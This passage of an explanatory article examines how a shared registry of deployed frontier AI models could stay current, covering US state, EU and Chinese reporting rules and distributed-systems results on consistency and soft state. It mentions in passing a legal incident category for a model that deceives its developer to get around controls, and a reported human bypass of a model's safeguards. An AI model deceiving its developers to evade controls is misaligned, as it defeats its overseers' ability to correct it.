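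A company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. When a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

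It isn't entirely clear who can face the daily penalty. Large frontier developers must file, but the penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define. The more natural reading excludes a company that hosts another firm's model, because the clause concerns only statements that the section requires. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a business subject to the developer's duties.

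DIGIT could ask developers for more information without a new law, because the Act allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency. A rule that developers must announce suspensions and changed safeguards would seem to fit, though the office would have to decide to make one.

### What the states learn and other operators don't

New York and Illinois define "deploying" a model as making it available to outsiders, and California's rules concern publication at release, so all three states have a separate channel for reporting internal use. Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review reports that New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter. A developer in California can specify another reasonable schedule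 itself, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California, according to The Paypers. New York and Illinois require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Judging by public accounts, the Amazon researchers'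 method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards would not qualify, because people did the bypassing and nobody reported injuries. Yet it preceded the year's largest change in that model's availability.

When a report reaches the state, other operators are unlikely to see it. New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their freedom-of-information laws. New York's office may share them with other government bodies, and from January 2028 it will produce a yearly report for the governor and leading legislators that combines the incidents and omits names. A competitor trying to learn from an incident in January 2027 might wait a year and still not know which model was involved. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a similar report to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027. Illinois will start its yearly reports in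 2029.

In both New York and Illinois, a developer that learns more after its first incident report "may" file an amended one but is not required to.

Unlike New York's legislation, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to renew their statements every year and to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could collect these summaries from many companies' websites, but the clause doesn't prescribe a common format, so each company might choose its own. The earlier version, which the first chamber passed to the second, also provides for a public list of developers, like New York's.

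In Illinois, the transparency report requirement seems to begin in January 2027 with the rest of the Act, because it has no separate starting date. But the reports have to summarise assessments made under a safety framework, which Illinois doesn't require until 1 January 2028, when the yearly audits also begin. Most large developers already have a framework because California requires one, so the gap may cause little trouble.

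### Europe, China and federal access

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and keep it up to date. A model falls into this class if its capabilities are high enough, which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

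The adopted Act requires less than an early draft, under which developers would have entered details of their models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their confidential registry with that draft. Under the adopted Act, providers must give notice when a model enters the class, but they don't have to announce each later change to its safeguards. The Act also sets no interval at which the Commission must revise its list.

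The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on updates. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They must update the report if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. With some exceptions, they must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Removing a classifier could well require an update. Suspending a model probably wouldn't, because a model is less dangerous when it is switched off. Other operators don't receive the full reports.

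China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the authorities. Providers must update the filing within 10 working days if the details change, and cancel it within 20 working days if the service ends. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply the same procedures to generative services of this kind. The authorities publish lists of filings.

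Even this rule would not have guaranteed a record of the Fable 5 outage. If a regulator had treated the shutdown on Friday 12 June as the end of the service, the deadline twenty working days later would have been 10 July, assuming no public holidays. The model returned on 1 July, so a company could have met the deadline without ever recording the outage.

Under Executive Order 14409, companies can choose whether to give the US federal government access to their models before release. Those that do have no legal duty to keep the government's information current. Because the White House keeps its model review framework secret, as De Mooy points out, other operators can't use the results.

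### How long a record can lawfully be wrong

The last column below gives the longest time each record about a company could be wrong, even if the company meets every deadline and acts in good faith.

| Record | What triggers an update, and the deadline | Must the company report a changed safeguard or a withdrawal? | Can other operators see it? | Longest lawful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency reports | New or substantially modified model; at or before deployment | Safeguard: only if it makes the model "substantially modified". Withdrawal: no | Yes, with redactions | No limit |
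| State safety frameworks | Material change to the framework; 30 days | Only if the framework itself changes | Yes, with redactions | 30 days |
| New York company statement | Material change or transfer of a model; otherwise two years | No | Names of companies that filed | Two years for minor changes; no set number of days for material ones |
| Illinois company statement | Material change or transfer of a model; otherwise one year | No | Names, under the earlier version of the bill | One year for minor changes; no set number of days for material ones |
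| Internal-use summaries, New York | Each quarter; 30 days after it ends | Only if it appears in a risk assessment | No | About four months |
| State incident reports | Learning of an incident; 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | No | No, apart from combined yearly figures | No limit before discovery, then 72 hours or 15 days |
| EU notification and list | Model meets the systemic-risk condition; two weeks | No | Yes, the list | Two weeks for a missing model; no limit for a changed safeguard |
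| EU Code of Practice reports | Risk case materially undermined; otherwise six months for the most capable models | Safeguard: if it undermines the risk case. Withdrawal: no general duty | Not the full reports | About six months for minor changes, longer under the exceptions |
| Chinese filings | Change in filed details, ten working days; end of service, 20 | Safeguard: only if the filed details change. Withdrawal: yes, if permanent | Published lists | About two weeks for changes, four for an ended service |
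| Federal access, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No legal duty | No | No limit |

The four-month delay for internal-use summaries comes from the quarterly schedule. If a company reassesses a risk on 1 July, the quarter ends on 30 September and the summary is due on 30 October, 121 days after the new assessment. The delay could be longer if the office agrees to another schedule.

The "No limit" entry in the first row matters most because that report is the only state record that both describes a particular model and is open to everyone. A developer that keeps a model on sale for two years without substantially modifying it could leave the original report in place the whole time. The report could then list the wrong restrictions and describe safeguards that no longer exist. The records with short deadlines mostly describe something else, such as the company's framework or a serious incident.

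A registry compiled from the official records would combine these limits. Even if it copied every state filing within seconds, it would still contain the errors in the last column, because faster copying doesn't make the original filings more current.

### System cards and independent indexes

In practice, operators learn most about each other's models from system cards, the long safety reports that developers publish at release. These began as voluntary documents, but under all three state laws a developer can now meet the duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in its system card. The cards often contain far more than the laws require. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two models share the same weights, which isn't among the items the statutes list.

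A system card documents a model's release. Checking whether the model is available today means looking at the developer's announcements, the cloud provider's catalogue and perhaps a status page, each updated on its own schedule. A planned retirement date isn't enough, because a model can be suspended without that date changing.

Developers may also redact published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore often tell that something is missing, but not whether it is relevant to the deployment in question.

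Independent indexes put such documents side by side, which saves readers a lot of searching. But if a company replaces a classifier without saying so, compilers such as those at Free Systems can't record the change. Machine-readable summaries like those in the Illinois law would let compilers update an index faster, but only with published information.

### Detection delay and reporting delay

The 72-hour rule is less strict than it sounds, because the clock starts only once the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition prevents a company from putting off its report until a long investigation is over. But neither condition applies before the company has noticed anything.

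An incident at Australia's Medicare portal involved access on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Those 84 days consist of a detection delay of 44 to 74 days, from the access to its discovery, and a reporting delay of 10 to 40 days, from the discovery to the notice. The length of each depends on which day in August OpenAI discovered the access.

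If a 72-hour deadline had covered this incident, OpenAI would have told the government within 47 to 77 days of the access instead of 84, or 7 to 37 days sooner. California's 15-day deadline might not have made the report any earlier, because a company that made the discovery on or after 26 August could have waited until 10 September.

The state laws might not have covered the incident anyway. Access to a portal isn't a "critical safety incident" unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater danger. Even a one-hour deadline would have left the Australian government uninformed for at least the first 44 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to report.

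## What agreement is possible when operators cannot coordinate reliably

Even an operator that notices every change immediately and announces it within a second can't ensure that everyone else's copy of the registry is correct at that moment. How closely the copies can agree depends on what the operators ask for, and some of the most reasonable-sounding requests are impossible for any design to meet.

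Suppose operator A runs a model and only A writes its registry entry, but operators B and C also hold copies of the entry. Version 7 of the entry lists a classifier that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. A then withdraws the classifier and issues version 8 to record this.

The strictest requirement is linearizability. Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* (1990) describes it as the illusion that each operation takes effect at a single instant between the request and the response. The three copies must behave like one to a reader, so once A has finished publishing version 8, anyone who asks A, B or C must get version 8 or a newer one.

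Eventual consistency requires much less. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) defines it to mean that every update eventually reaches every working copy, and that copies that have received the same updates eventually become equal. There is no deadline, so the guarantee allows C to show version 7 for a week. C could even have received both versions and still show version 7 until its software determines which to keep. The paper also proposes strong eventual consistency, which requires copies that have received the same updates to agree immediately. Even then, B and C may differ if only B has received version 8.

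### Always an answer, and always the latest one

In a talk in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved this conjecture, now called the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They define consistency as linearizability. A service is available if every request to a working server eventually gets an answer, and it tolerates partitions if it stays consistent and available even when the network loses any number of messages.

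The proof needs only one entry. Suppose a design keeps all these promises, and the network loses every message between C and the other two. A publishes version 8. Because the service is available, the update completes even though C receives nothing. A customer then asks C for the entry, and availability also requires C to answer. But C has received exactly the messages it would have received if A had published nothing, so it answers with version 7. The update was complete before the customer asked, so this answer breaks linearizability.

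Gilbert and Lynch show that without clocks, C can't be guaranteed to return the latest version even when the network loses no messages, because C can't tell a lost message from a late one. C has to answer eventually, and however long it waits, version 8 may arrive a moment later, making its answer wrong even though no message was lost.

Timers solve this smaller problem. If every message that isn't lost arrives within a known time, C can ask A for the newest version, wait long enough for a reply, and use its own copy only if none comes. C's answers are then out of date only when the network has lost a message.

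Gilbert and Lynch also describe a service in which a central computer numbers each new value and keeps resending it until every other computer confirms receiving it. A computer that can't reach the central one answers with the highest-numbered value it has received. Once the network has gone a set time without losing a message, every read returns a value at least as recent as the last one written before that period began. A registry could use this design without putting anyone in charge of all the entries, since each author can run the central computer for its own.

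Even with timers, a registry can't guarantee both that every operator gets an answer and that the answer is the latest version if the network can lose messages.

### A vote that always ends

Operators sometimes have to make a joint decision, such as whether to adopt a new risk threshold. Computer scientists call this problem consensus. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* gives three requirements: every working participant decides in finite time, they all reach the same decision, and at least one of them proposed it.

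Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement if even one participant may stop without warning. This holds even when the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, provided that a message may take any length of time to arrive. The proof also assumes that participants have no clocks, so they cannot tell a stopped participant from a slow one, and that they follow fixed rules without making random choices.

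A vote is open if it can still go either way. The proof first shows that at least one vote is open at the start. Suppose the operators' initial preferences always fixed the outcome. Some sets of preferences would lead to yes and others to no. Any set can be turned into any other by changing one operator's preference at a time, so at some point a change by one operator, say C, would flip the outcome. But if C stops before it sends anything, A and B can't see its preference, so they decide the same way in both cases. This contradicts the claim that C's change flips the outcome.

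The next step is to show that the network can always deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the vote open. If it couldn't, the outcome would at some point depend on whether that message arrived before or after one other event. If the two events concern different operators, their order can't matter, because both orders lead to the same situation. If both concern C, C could fall silent just before them. A and B must still reach a decision, since C may have stopped for good. But C may only be slow, in which case its two events could still happen in either order after A and B have decided, so their order can't determine the outcome.

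By repeating this step, the network can keep the vote open forever, even though it delivers every message and no operator stops. The possibility that an operator might have stopped is enough to allow this.

The theorem still allows a registry to use a voting procedure that never produces two conflicting decisions and nearly always finishes, but the registry can't guarantee that every vote will finish. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways around this limit. If messages have a known maximum delay, operators can treat any operator that misses the deadline as absent. If the procedure uses coin tosses, the vote can end with probability 1, though without a fixed deadline. Fischer and colleagues also give a procedure that always works if more than half the participants are running at the start and none of them stops midway.

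### Acting only if the others act

Suppose two cloud companies offer the same risky model. Each will switch the model off only if it is certain the other will do so at the same time, because a company that acts alone loses customers to its rival. They can exchange messages, but any message may get lost.

This is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978 with two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messenger. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* why no exchange of messages solves it. Suppose the first general proposes noon. He won't attack until he knows the proposal arrived, so the second general confirms. But now the second general won't attack until he knows his confirmation arrived, and so on.

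The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose a procedure needs some minimum number of delivered messages to succeed. The sender of the last message acts without learning whether it arrived. Since the companies always act together, the recipient must act even if that message is lost. So the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the minimum. The companies have no plan to act without any communication, so the only procedure safe for both is one under which neither ever acts.

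Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They prove that two parties can be certain of acting together only if the action is common knowledge between them, and each message adds at most one level of this knowledge. When messages can get lost or take any length of time, they cannot make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them.

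Publishing a suspension in a registry therefore doesn't give operators common knowledge of it, and read receipts don't help. Even reliable delivery may not be enough. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and neither party can tell which. Each further level of "she knows that he knows" then takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the parties never attain it.

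A shared clock can make common knowledge possible. At five o'clock, everyone who can see the clock has common knowledge that it is five. If messages are also certain to arrive within one second, a message stamped with its sending time becomes common knowledge one second after that time. Real clocks and networks are less exact, but the companies may not need to act at exactly the same moment. With reliable delivery, they can ensure they act within a few seconds of each other.

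If messages can get lost, operators can settle for a high probability of agreement instead of certainty. When the network loses one message in ten at random, the chance of losing all five copies of a message is one in 100,000. This assumes that losses are independent, but a cut cable would lose all five copies.

### One author per entry

Keeping copies of an entry up to date is easier than voting or acting together. If each entry has a single author, two operators never make competing changes to it, and the sequence number settles which of two versions to keep. Write the rule "keep the higher number" as merge(x, y), where x and y are the numbers of the two versions. It has three properties:

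- It is commutative: merge(7, 8) = merge(8, 7) = 8. If version 7 gets held up and reaches B after version 8, B still ends up with version 8.
- It is associative: merge(merge(7, 8), 9) = merge(7, merge(8, 9)) = 9. B can combine what it has before passing it on, or pass everything on separately, and C gets the same result.
- It is idempotent: merge(8, 8) = 8. A can send version 8 a hundred times without doing any harm.

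All three properties hold because the largest number in a collection doesn't depend on the order, grouping or repetition of the numbers. So any two operators that have received the same versions hold the same entry, which is called strong eventual consistency. They don't need a vote, a central computer or accurate clocks.

Such an entry is a simple conflict-free replicated data type. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines these types by two properties, that anyone can change any copy without consulting the holders of the others, and that copies that have received the same updates reach the same state. The 2011 paper by Shapiro and colleagues gave conditions that guarantee this convergence. The possible states must be ordered so that any two have a least upper bound, which is the lowest state at least as high as both. Merging two copies must produce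 this bound, and an update must never move a copy down the order. Versions of an entry are ordered by sequence number, so the least upper bound of versions 7 and 8 is version 8.

A registry is a table with many such entries. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) describes how a table can be merged row by row if each row has a merge rule of this kind. Shapiro and colleagues' paper includes an example close to a registry, a list of numbers in which each participant may raise only its own. Merging two lists takes the larger number in each position. The guarantee holds even if all participants but one crash.

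The rule depends on careful numbering. Two of A's servers must not both issue a version 8, so they need a shared counter, which A can maintain without coordinating with other companies. If A restores an old backup and starts again from version 5, everyone who holds version 8 will ignore its announcements until the counter passes 8. Shapiro and colleagues also assume that participants follow the rules. An author that deliberately sends operators different texts labeled version 8 can keep their copies inconsistent for as long as that version is the latest.

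Agreement would be much harder if B and C could both edit A's entry, because each might issue its own version 8 during a partition. A common remedy is to keep the change with the later timestamp, which makes the copies match but discards the other change, even if it recorded a suspension.

### Which tasks need agreement

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") helps to separate the tasks that operators can do alone from those that need coordination. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain in *Keeping CALM* that a task has a consistent solution without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its results but never overturn them.

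In a deadlock, several programs wait for one another in a circle. Once a computer in the network has found the circle, nothing it hears later can make the finding wrong, so it can report the deadlock immediately. Before a computer can safely delete data that seems unused, however, it has to hear from all the others, because any of them may still refer to the data.

Similarly, in a registry, "an evaluator has broken this safeguard" stays true whatever arrives later, but "no evaluator has broken this safeguard" may turn out false with the next message. To be certain of the second statement, an operator would have to hear from every evaluator, which requires a complete list of them. Monotonic tasks never need a list of participants, so B can store a finding from an evaluator it has never heard of.

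| Task | Must others agree first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an entry for a new deployment | No | Nobody else writes to that entry |
| Update an entry or record a suspension | No | The author's higher number replaces the old version |
| Add an evaluator's finding | No | The evaluator writes its own entry, which refers to the deployment's version hash |
| State that nobody has found a problem | Yes | One missing report could make it false |
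| Give a deployment a name that nobody else uses | Yes | Two operators might choose the same name at the same time |
| Set a shared risk threshold | Yes | The operators have to choose one of several proposals |
| Suspend a model only if all others do | Yes | Each operator has to be sure of what the rest will do |

Good design can ease most of the tasks in the lower half of the table. If identifiers begin with the operator's name, as in "anthropic / fable-5.1", each operator can name its own deployments without asking anyone. Operator names still have to be unique, but operators could use their internet domain names, which other organisations already keep unique.

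A standards body could publish a risk threshold as a separate registry entry, and each operator could then state which version it applies. The body's members would still have to agree on the threshold, but they can meet and wait a week for a late reply. Operators could still ignore the threshold.

A joint suspension is the hardest agreement to coordinate. Operators can fix a date well in advance or accept a gap between the first suspension and the last. An operator can also suspend alone and announce it, which gives the others evidence that it has acted but doesn't guarantee that any of them will follow.

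The theorem also affects how a registry should word its answers. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of an election with three voters. After one vote for each candidate, officials can safely announce "no majority yet" if everyone understands that a winner may follow. If people take the announcement as the final result, officials must first close the polls so that no later vote can contradict it. Similarly, C can safely report that the newest version it has received is version 7, which lists a classifier. That report remains true when version 8 arrives. If C reports only that the classifier is on, version 8 may prove it wrong.

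Hellerstein points out that the theorem has limits. The original proof covers only queries in the database language Datalog, though his paper extends the result to many other tasks. The proof also assumes that messages can take any length of time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the "only if" half can fail when computers work in synchronised rounds and send every message to all the others, but operators on different continents can't count on those conditions.

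### Six hours apart

Suppose a fourth operator, D, joins the registry. At 09:00 the link between A and B on one side and C and D on the other fails for six hours. The failure stops only the registry's messages, so customers on both sides can still use A's model through a cloud platform. At 10:00 A withdraws the model's classifier because of a fault and issues version 8.

In the refusing design, an operator gives out an entry only after checking with the entry's author that the version is current. In the answering design, the operator gives out the newest version it has.

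| Time | What happens | A and B, either design | C and D, refusing design | C and D, answering design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Classifier on, link working | Version 7 | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| 09:00 | Link fails | Version 7 | No answer | Version 7, correct |
| 10:00 | A withdraws the classifier | Version 8 | No answer | Version 7, wrong |
| 15:00 | Link returns | Version 8 | Version 8 | Version 8 |

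With the refusing design, nobody reads a wrong entry, but C and D go six hours without an answer, including the hour when version 7 was still correct. A and B likewise get no answer about C's and D's entries. With the answering design, C and D always get an answer, but for five hours that answer lists a classifier that is no longer running. If D sends the model a batch of its users' requests at 11:00, D relies on a protection that A removed an hour earlier.

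The refusing design would be worse if it relied on a majority instead of the author. Many databases require more than half of their members to confirm each change, or three of the four here. Neither side has three, so A couldn't record the withdrawal before 15:00, and B would learn nothing about it from the registry.

When the link returns, the single-author rule makes the copies easy to reconcile. Suppose C updated one of its own entries from version 20 to 21 at noon. A and B receive version 21 of C's entry, C and D receive version 8 of A's, and the order in which the messages arrive doesn't matter. But merging can't undo what D did at 11:00. D would have to check five hours of requests for any that the classifier would have blocked.

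The answering design is the better default for a registry if each answer includes the version number and the time when the operator last heard from the author. The reader usually knows how much is at stake, which the registry has no way to determine. D could set its software to stop calling the model when its copy of the entry is more than an hour old. Someone compiling last month's test results could use the same copy whatever its age.

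## Periodic announcement and expiry

C and D received version 8 as soon as the six-hour outage ended, so somebody must have sent it to them again. A could keep a list of the operators that hadn't confirmed version 8 and keep trying each of them. Or it could repeat its current entry at regular intervals without keeping a list, so that any operator that misses one announcement gets the next.

Suppose A announces its entry every hour (the refresh interval) and asks receivers to keep it for three and a half hours (the lifetime) unless they hear from A again. A bad day might look like this:

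| Time | Operator A | Operator B's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Sends number 7: classifier on | Stores it, with a timer set for 12:30 |
| 10:00 | Sends number 8, with the same contents | Resets the timer to 13:30 |
| 11:00 | Sends number 9, which the network loses | Still number 8 |
| 11:20 | Switches the classifier off | Number 8, now wrong |
| 12:00 | Sends number 10: classifier off | Replaces the contents and resets the timer to 15:30 |
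| 12:10 | Its announcement server breaks down | Number 10 |
| 15:30 | Still silent | Drops the entry |

B never sends A anything. Losing announcement 9 at 11:00 did no harm because it contained nothing new. The change at 11:20 left B with a wrong entry for 40 minutes, until the next scheduled announcement. The sequence number rises even when the contents stay the same, so that a delayed copy of announcement 7 can't restart B's timer.

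B's copy is soft state, which the receiver drops in normal operation unless somebody refreshes it. With hard state, A would announce the entry only at 09:00 and 11:20, resending each message until B confirmed it, and B would keep the entry until A told it to remove it. That takes far fewer messages, but if A never recovers from its breakdown at 12:10, B may keep the entry indefinitely. *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols* (Lui, Misra and Rubenstein, 2004) distinguishes the two by the role of the timer. A hard-state system may have a timer too, but only as a fallback for when the normal removal message fails.

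### From routers to conference listings

David Clark, one of the internet's chief architects, introduced the term "soft state" in 1988, in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. He used it for information that routers keep about the traffic passing through them, such as what kind of service it needs. If the computers at either end resend this information periodically, a router that loses it in a crash will soon have it again, without any special recovery procedure.

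The Session Announcement Protocol (SAP) applied the idea to a public directory. In the 1990s, researchers held video conferences over an experimental network that could deliver one packet to many receivers at once, and needed a way to find out which ones were on. *Session Announcement Protocol* (Handley, Perkins and Whelan, 2000) describes how the organiser of a conference repeatedly announces it to a well-known address, without knowing whether anyone is listening. Anyone who listens for long enough receives the full list of conferences.

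SAP limits the total announcement traffic in a group, by default to 4,000 bits per second. Each announcer counts the announcements it hears and calculates how often everyone can repeat theirs within the limit, with a minimum interval of 300 seconds. If announcements are 1,000 bytes, 150 conferences can each be announced every five minutes, but 1,200 only every 40 minutes. The announcer then shifts each transmission by a random amount, up to a third of the interval in either direction. It recalculates the time just before sending, so that announcers don't all transmit at once when a broken link returns.

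A listener deletes a conference when its published end time has passed, when a deletion message arrives, or when nothing has arrived for ten intervals or one hour, whichever is longer. Handley and colleagues chose the one-hour minimum to allow for short partitions. A 1996 draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, had set the minimum at half an hour.

### A table sent over a lossy channel

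By the end of the 1990s many internet protocols used soft state, and engineers disagreed about whether its robustness justified the repeated messages. Raman and McCanne (1999), in *A Model, Analysis, and Protocol Framework for Soft State-based Communication*, tried to settle this with a formal model. A sender has a table of keys and values and may add, change or delete rows at any time. It announces the rows one after another over a channel with limited capacity that loses some messages. Receivers store the rows they receive and delete those that the sender stops refreshing. In a registry, the key would be the identifier of a deployment and the value would be the rest of its entry.

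They define the consistency of a row as the probability that the sender and receiver have the same value for its key. The consistency of the whole system is this probability averaged over all the rows in the sender's table, and then over time.

In her doctoral dissertation, *A Framework for Interactive Multicast Data Transport in the Internet*, Raman (2000) reports that consistency in this model lay between 85% and 95% when the channel lost 1% to 10% of messages and each row had a 15% chance of ending after every transmission. Those rows averaged about seven transmissions each. When the chance of ending was 10%, about 90% of the capacity went to repeating rows that the receiver already had. Raman points out that the repeats still help receivers that join late or restart after a crash.

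The biggest improvement came from letting receivers report what they had missed. The sender then moved the missing row from a slow queue of routine repeats to a fast queue for new rows. Raman and McCanne found that this raised consistency by up to 55% without using more network capacity. In one simulation with 40% loss, consistency rose to nearly 100%, but the exact gain is a little uncertain because the starting point is 60% in the dissertation's text and about 80% in a figure caption. Once the reports took up 70% of the capacity, too little remained for the rows, and consistency collapsed.

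These percentages don't carry over directly to a registry of AI models, which would have a few dozen or a few hundred entries and plenty of capacity. The definition also averages only over rows in the sender's table, so it ignores a row that the sender has deleted but a receiver still shows. A registry can't ignore such rows, because one of the main purposes of expiry is to remove entries for models that are no longer deployed.

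### How old a copy gets

Let R be the refresh interval, D the time a message takes to arrive, and p the probability that the network loses a message, independently of the others. If the network lost no messages, the latest announcement a receiver has would be between D and D + R old, or D + R/2 on average.

Losses lengthen some of the gaps between arrivals to 2R, 3R or more. The average gap is R/(1 − p), and the average of the squared gap is R²(1 + p)/(1 − p)². Someone who looks at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one. The average time since the last arrival is therefore the average squared gap divided by twice the average gap. Adding D, because each announcement was already that old on arrival, gives

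average age = D + R(1 + p) / (2(1 − p)).

With R = 1 hour and p = 0.05, this comes to 33 minutes plus D, which is normally a few seconds at most. Losing one message in twenty adds only about three minutes to the 30 minutes that would remain without losses. An operator that wants fresher copies should shorten the interval before trying to reduce losses.

The formula also gives the average time before a receiver learns of a change that the author holds until the next scheduled announcement. The change waits R/2 on average for that announcement, then takes D to be delivered. Each lost announcement adds another R, and an average of p/(1 − p) are lost before one gets through.

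### How often an entry expires by mistake

An entry that is announced hourly and expires 3.5 hours after the last announcement received survives two consecutive losses but not three. Let k be the number of consecutive losses that causes an expiry. If the network loses each announcement independently with probability p, the probability that it loses the next k announcements after one arrives is p^k.

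For k = 3 and p = 0.05, this probability is 0.000125, or one in 8,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so a receiver gets about 8,322 of the hourly announcements for each entry, and its copy of the entry falsely expires about once a year. If 30 operators each hold copies of 40 entries, the 1,200 copies falsely expire about 1,250 times a year in total. Each false expiry lasts about 33 minutes on average, until the next announcement arrives.

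With k = 6 and a lifetime of 6.5 hours, the figure falls to about 0.16 a year over all 1,200 pairs, or one in six years. However, if A's server breaks down for good, B keeps A's entry for about six hours on average, compared with about three with the shorter lifetime.

The sample entry for Fable 5.1 fails this test. Its author announces it once a day, and it expires exactly a day later. Even if no message were lost, the entry would lapse briefly every day, because the author sends the next announcement only as the last one expires, and it takes time to arrive. A lifetime of three and a half days would solve this.

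Receivers can also ask for what they have missed, as in Raman and McCanne's model. Suppose B sends A one request whenever an hourly announcement is ten minutes late. The request or the reply is lost about one time in ten, so an announcement fails to arrive about once in 200 times instead of once in 20. With k = 3, this cuts the 1,250 false expiries a year to about one, without changing the lifetime.

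All these figures assume that losses are independent, but real losses often aren't. If the network still lost one announcement in twenty overall, but half of all losses were followed by another, the 1,200 pairs would have about 8,200 false expiries a year at k = 6, instead of 0.16.

Outages are worse still. If B's connection fails for six hours, it misses six hourly announcements of every entry, so all 40 of its copies expire, even with the longer lifetime. Under the independent-loss formula, that many expiries would take about 250 years. Requesting the entries again doesn't help, because the request has to use the same failed connection. A designer should therefore base the lifetime mainly on the longest outage that entries should survive, as Handley and colleagues did with their one-hour minimum, and use the formula only to check that ordinary losses are not a problem.

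### Five designs between soft and hard

Soft and hard state can be mixed. Ji, Ge and colleagues (2007), in *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols*, a journal version of work first presented in 2003, modelled five designs:

| Design | New and changed entries | End of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pure soft state | Sent once, then repeated on schedule | Timer runs out |
| Soft state with explicit removal | Sent once, then repeated on schedule | Removal message, with the timer as a backup |
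| Soft state with reliable updates | Resent until confirmed, and also repeated on schedule | Timer runs out |
| Soft state with reliable updates and removal | Resent until confirmed, and also repeated on schedule | Removal message, resent until confirmed, with the timer as a backup |
| Pure hard state | Resent until confirmed, never repeated after that | Removal message, resent until confirmed |

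They measured the share of time that sender and receiver disagree, including time when the receiver still keeps something the sender has removed, which Raman and McCanne's definition leaves out. They also counted the messages each design needs.

Feldmann's lecture slides, *Data Networks State*, take their settings from the file-sharing network Kazaa. The average piece of state lasts 30 minutes and changes every 20 seconds. The sender refreshes it every 5 seconds, the receiver drops it after 15 seconds without a refresh, and the network loses 2% of messages. Over the average lifetime, that makes about 360 refreshes and 90 updates.

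Explicit removal made the copies noticeably more consistent and added very little traffic, since it takes only one message after the hundreds already sent to maintain the state. The best timeout was about twice the refresh interval. A timeout shorter than the interval caused constant false removals. As the timeout grew beyond twice the interval, the designs without reliable removal got steadily worse, because receivers kept state that the sender had already dropped.

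The result on explicit removal should hold for a registry, but the best timeout will probably be different. In the Kazaa setting something ends every half-hour, so the time spent holding dead state adds up quickly. An AI deployment lasts for months. With hourly announcements and 5% loss, an entry that expired after two missed announcements would disappear by mistake about 21 times a year at every receiver, and the only benefit would be noticing a rare event an hour or so earlier.

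### The best refresh interval

Lui and colleagues asked why internet engineers kept choosing soft state even though it was less consistent than hard state in both earlier analyses. They first examined the drawbacks of each choice of refresh interval.

Over a deployment of length T, its author sends about T/R refreshes, each at a cost m, and the network loses about pT/R of them. Lui and colleagues assume for simplicity that a single loss makes the receiver drop the entry, so each loss means setting it up again at a cost s. When the deployment ends, the receiver has probability q of keeping a stale entry for about R, at a cost h per unit of time. In pure soft state q is 1, because every entry stays until it expires. With an explicit removal message q falls to p, because the entry goes stale only if the network loses that message.

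There is one more cost, for the time that the two sides disagree after a loss. The number of losses is proportional to 1/R and the length of each disagreement is proportional to R, so their product doesn't depend on the interval. Leaving out everything that stays the same whatever the interval, the cost is

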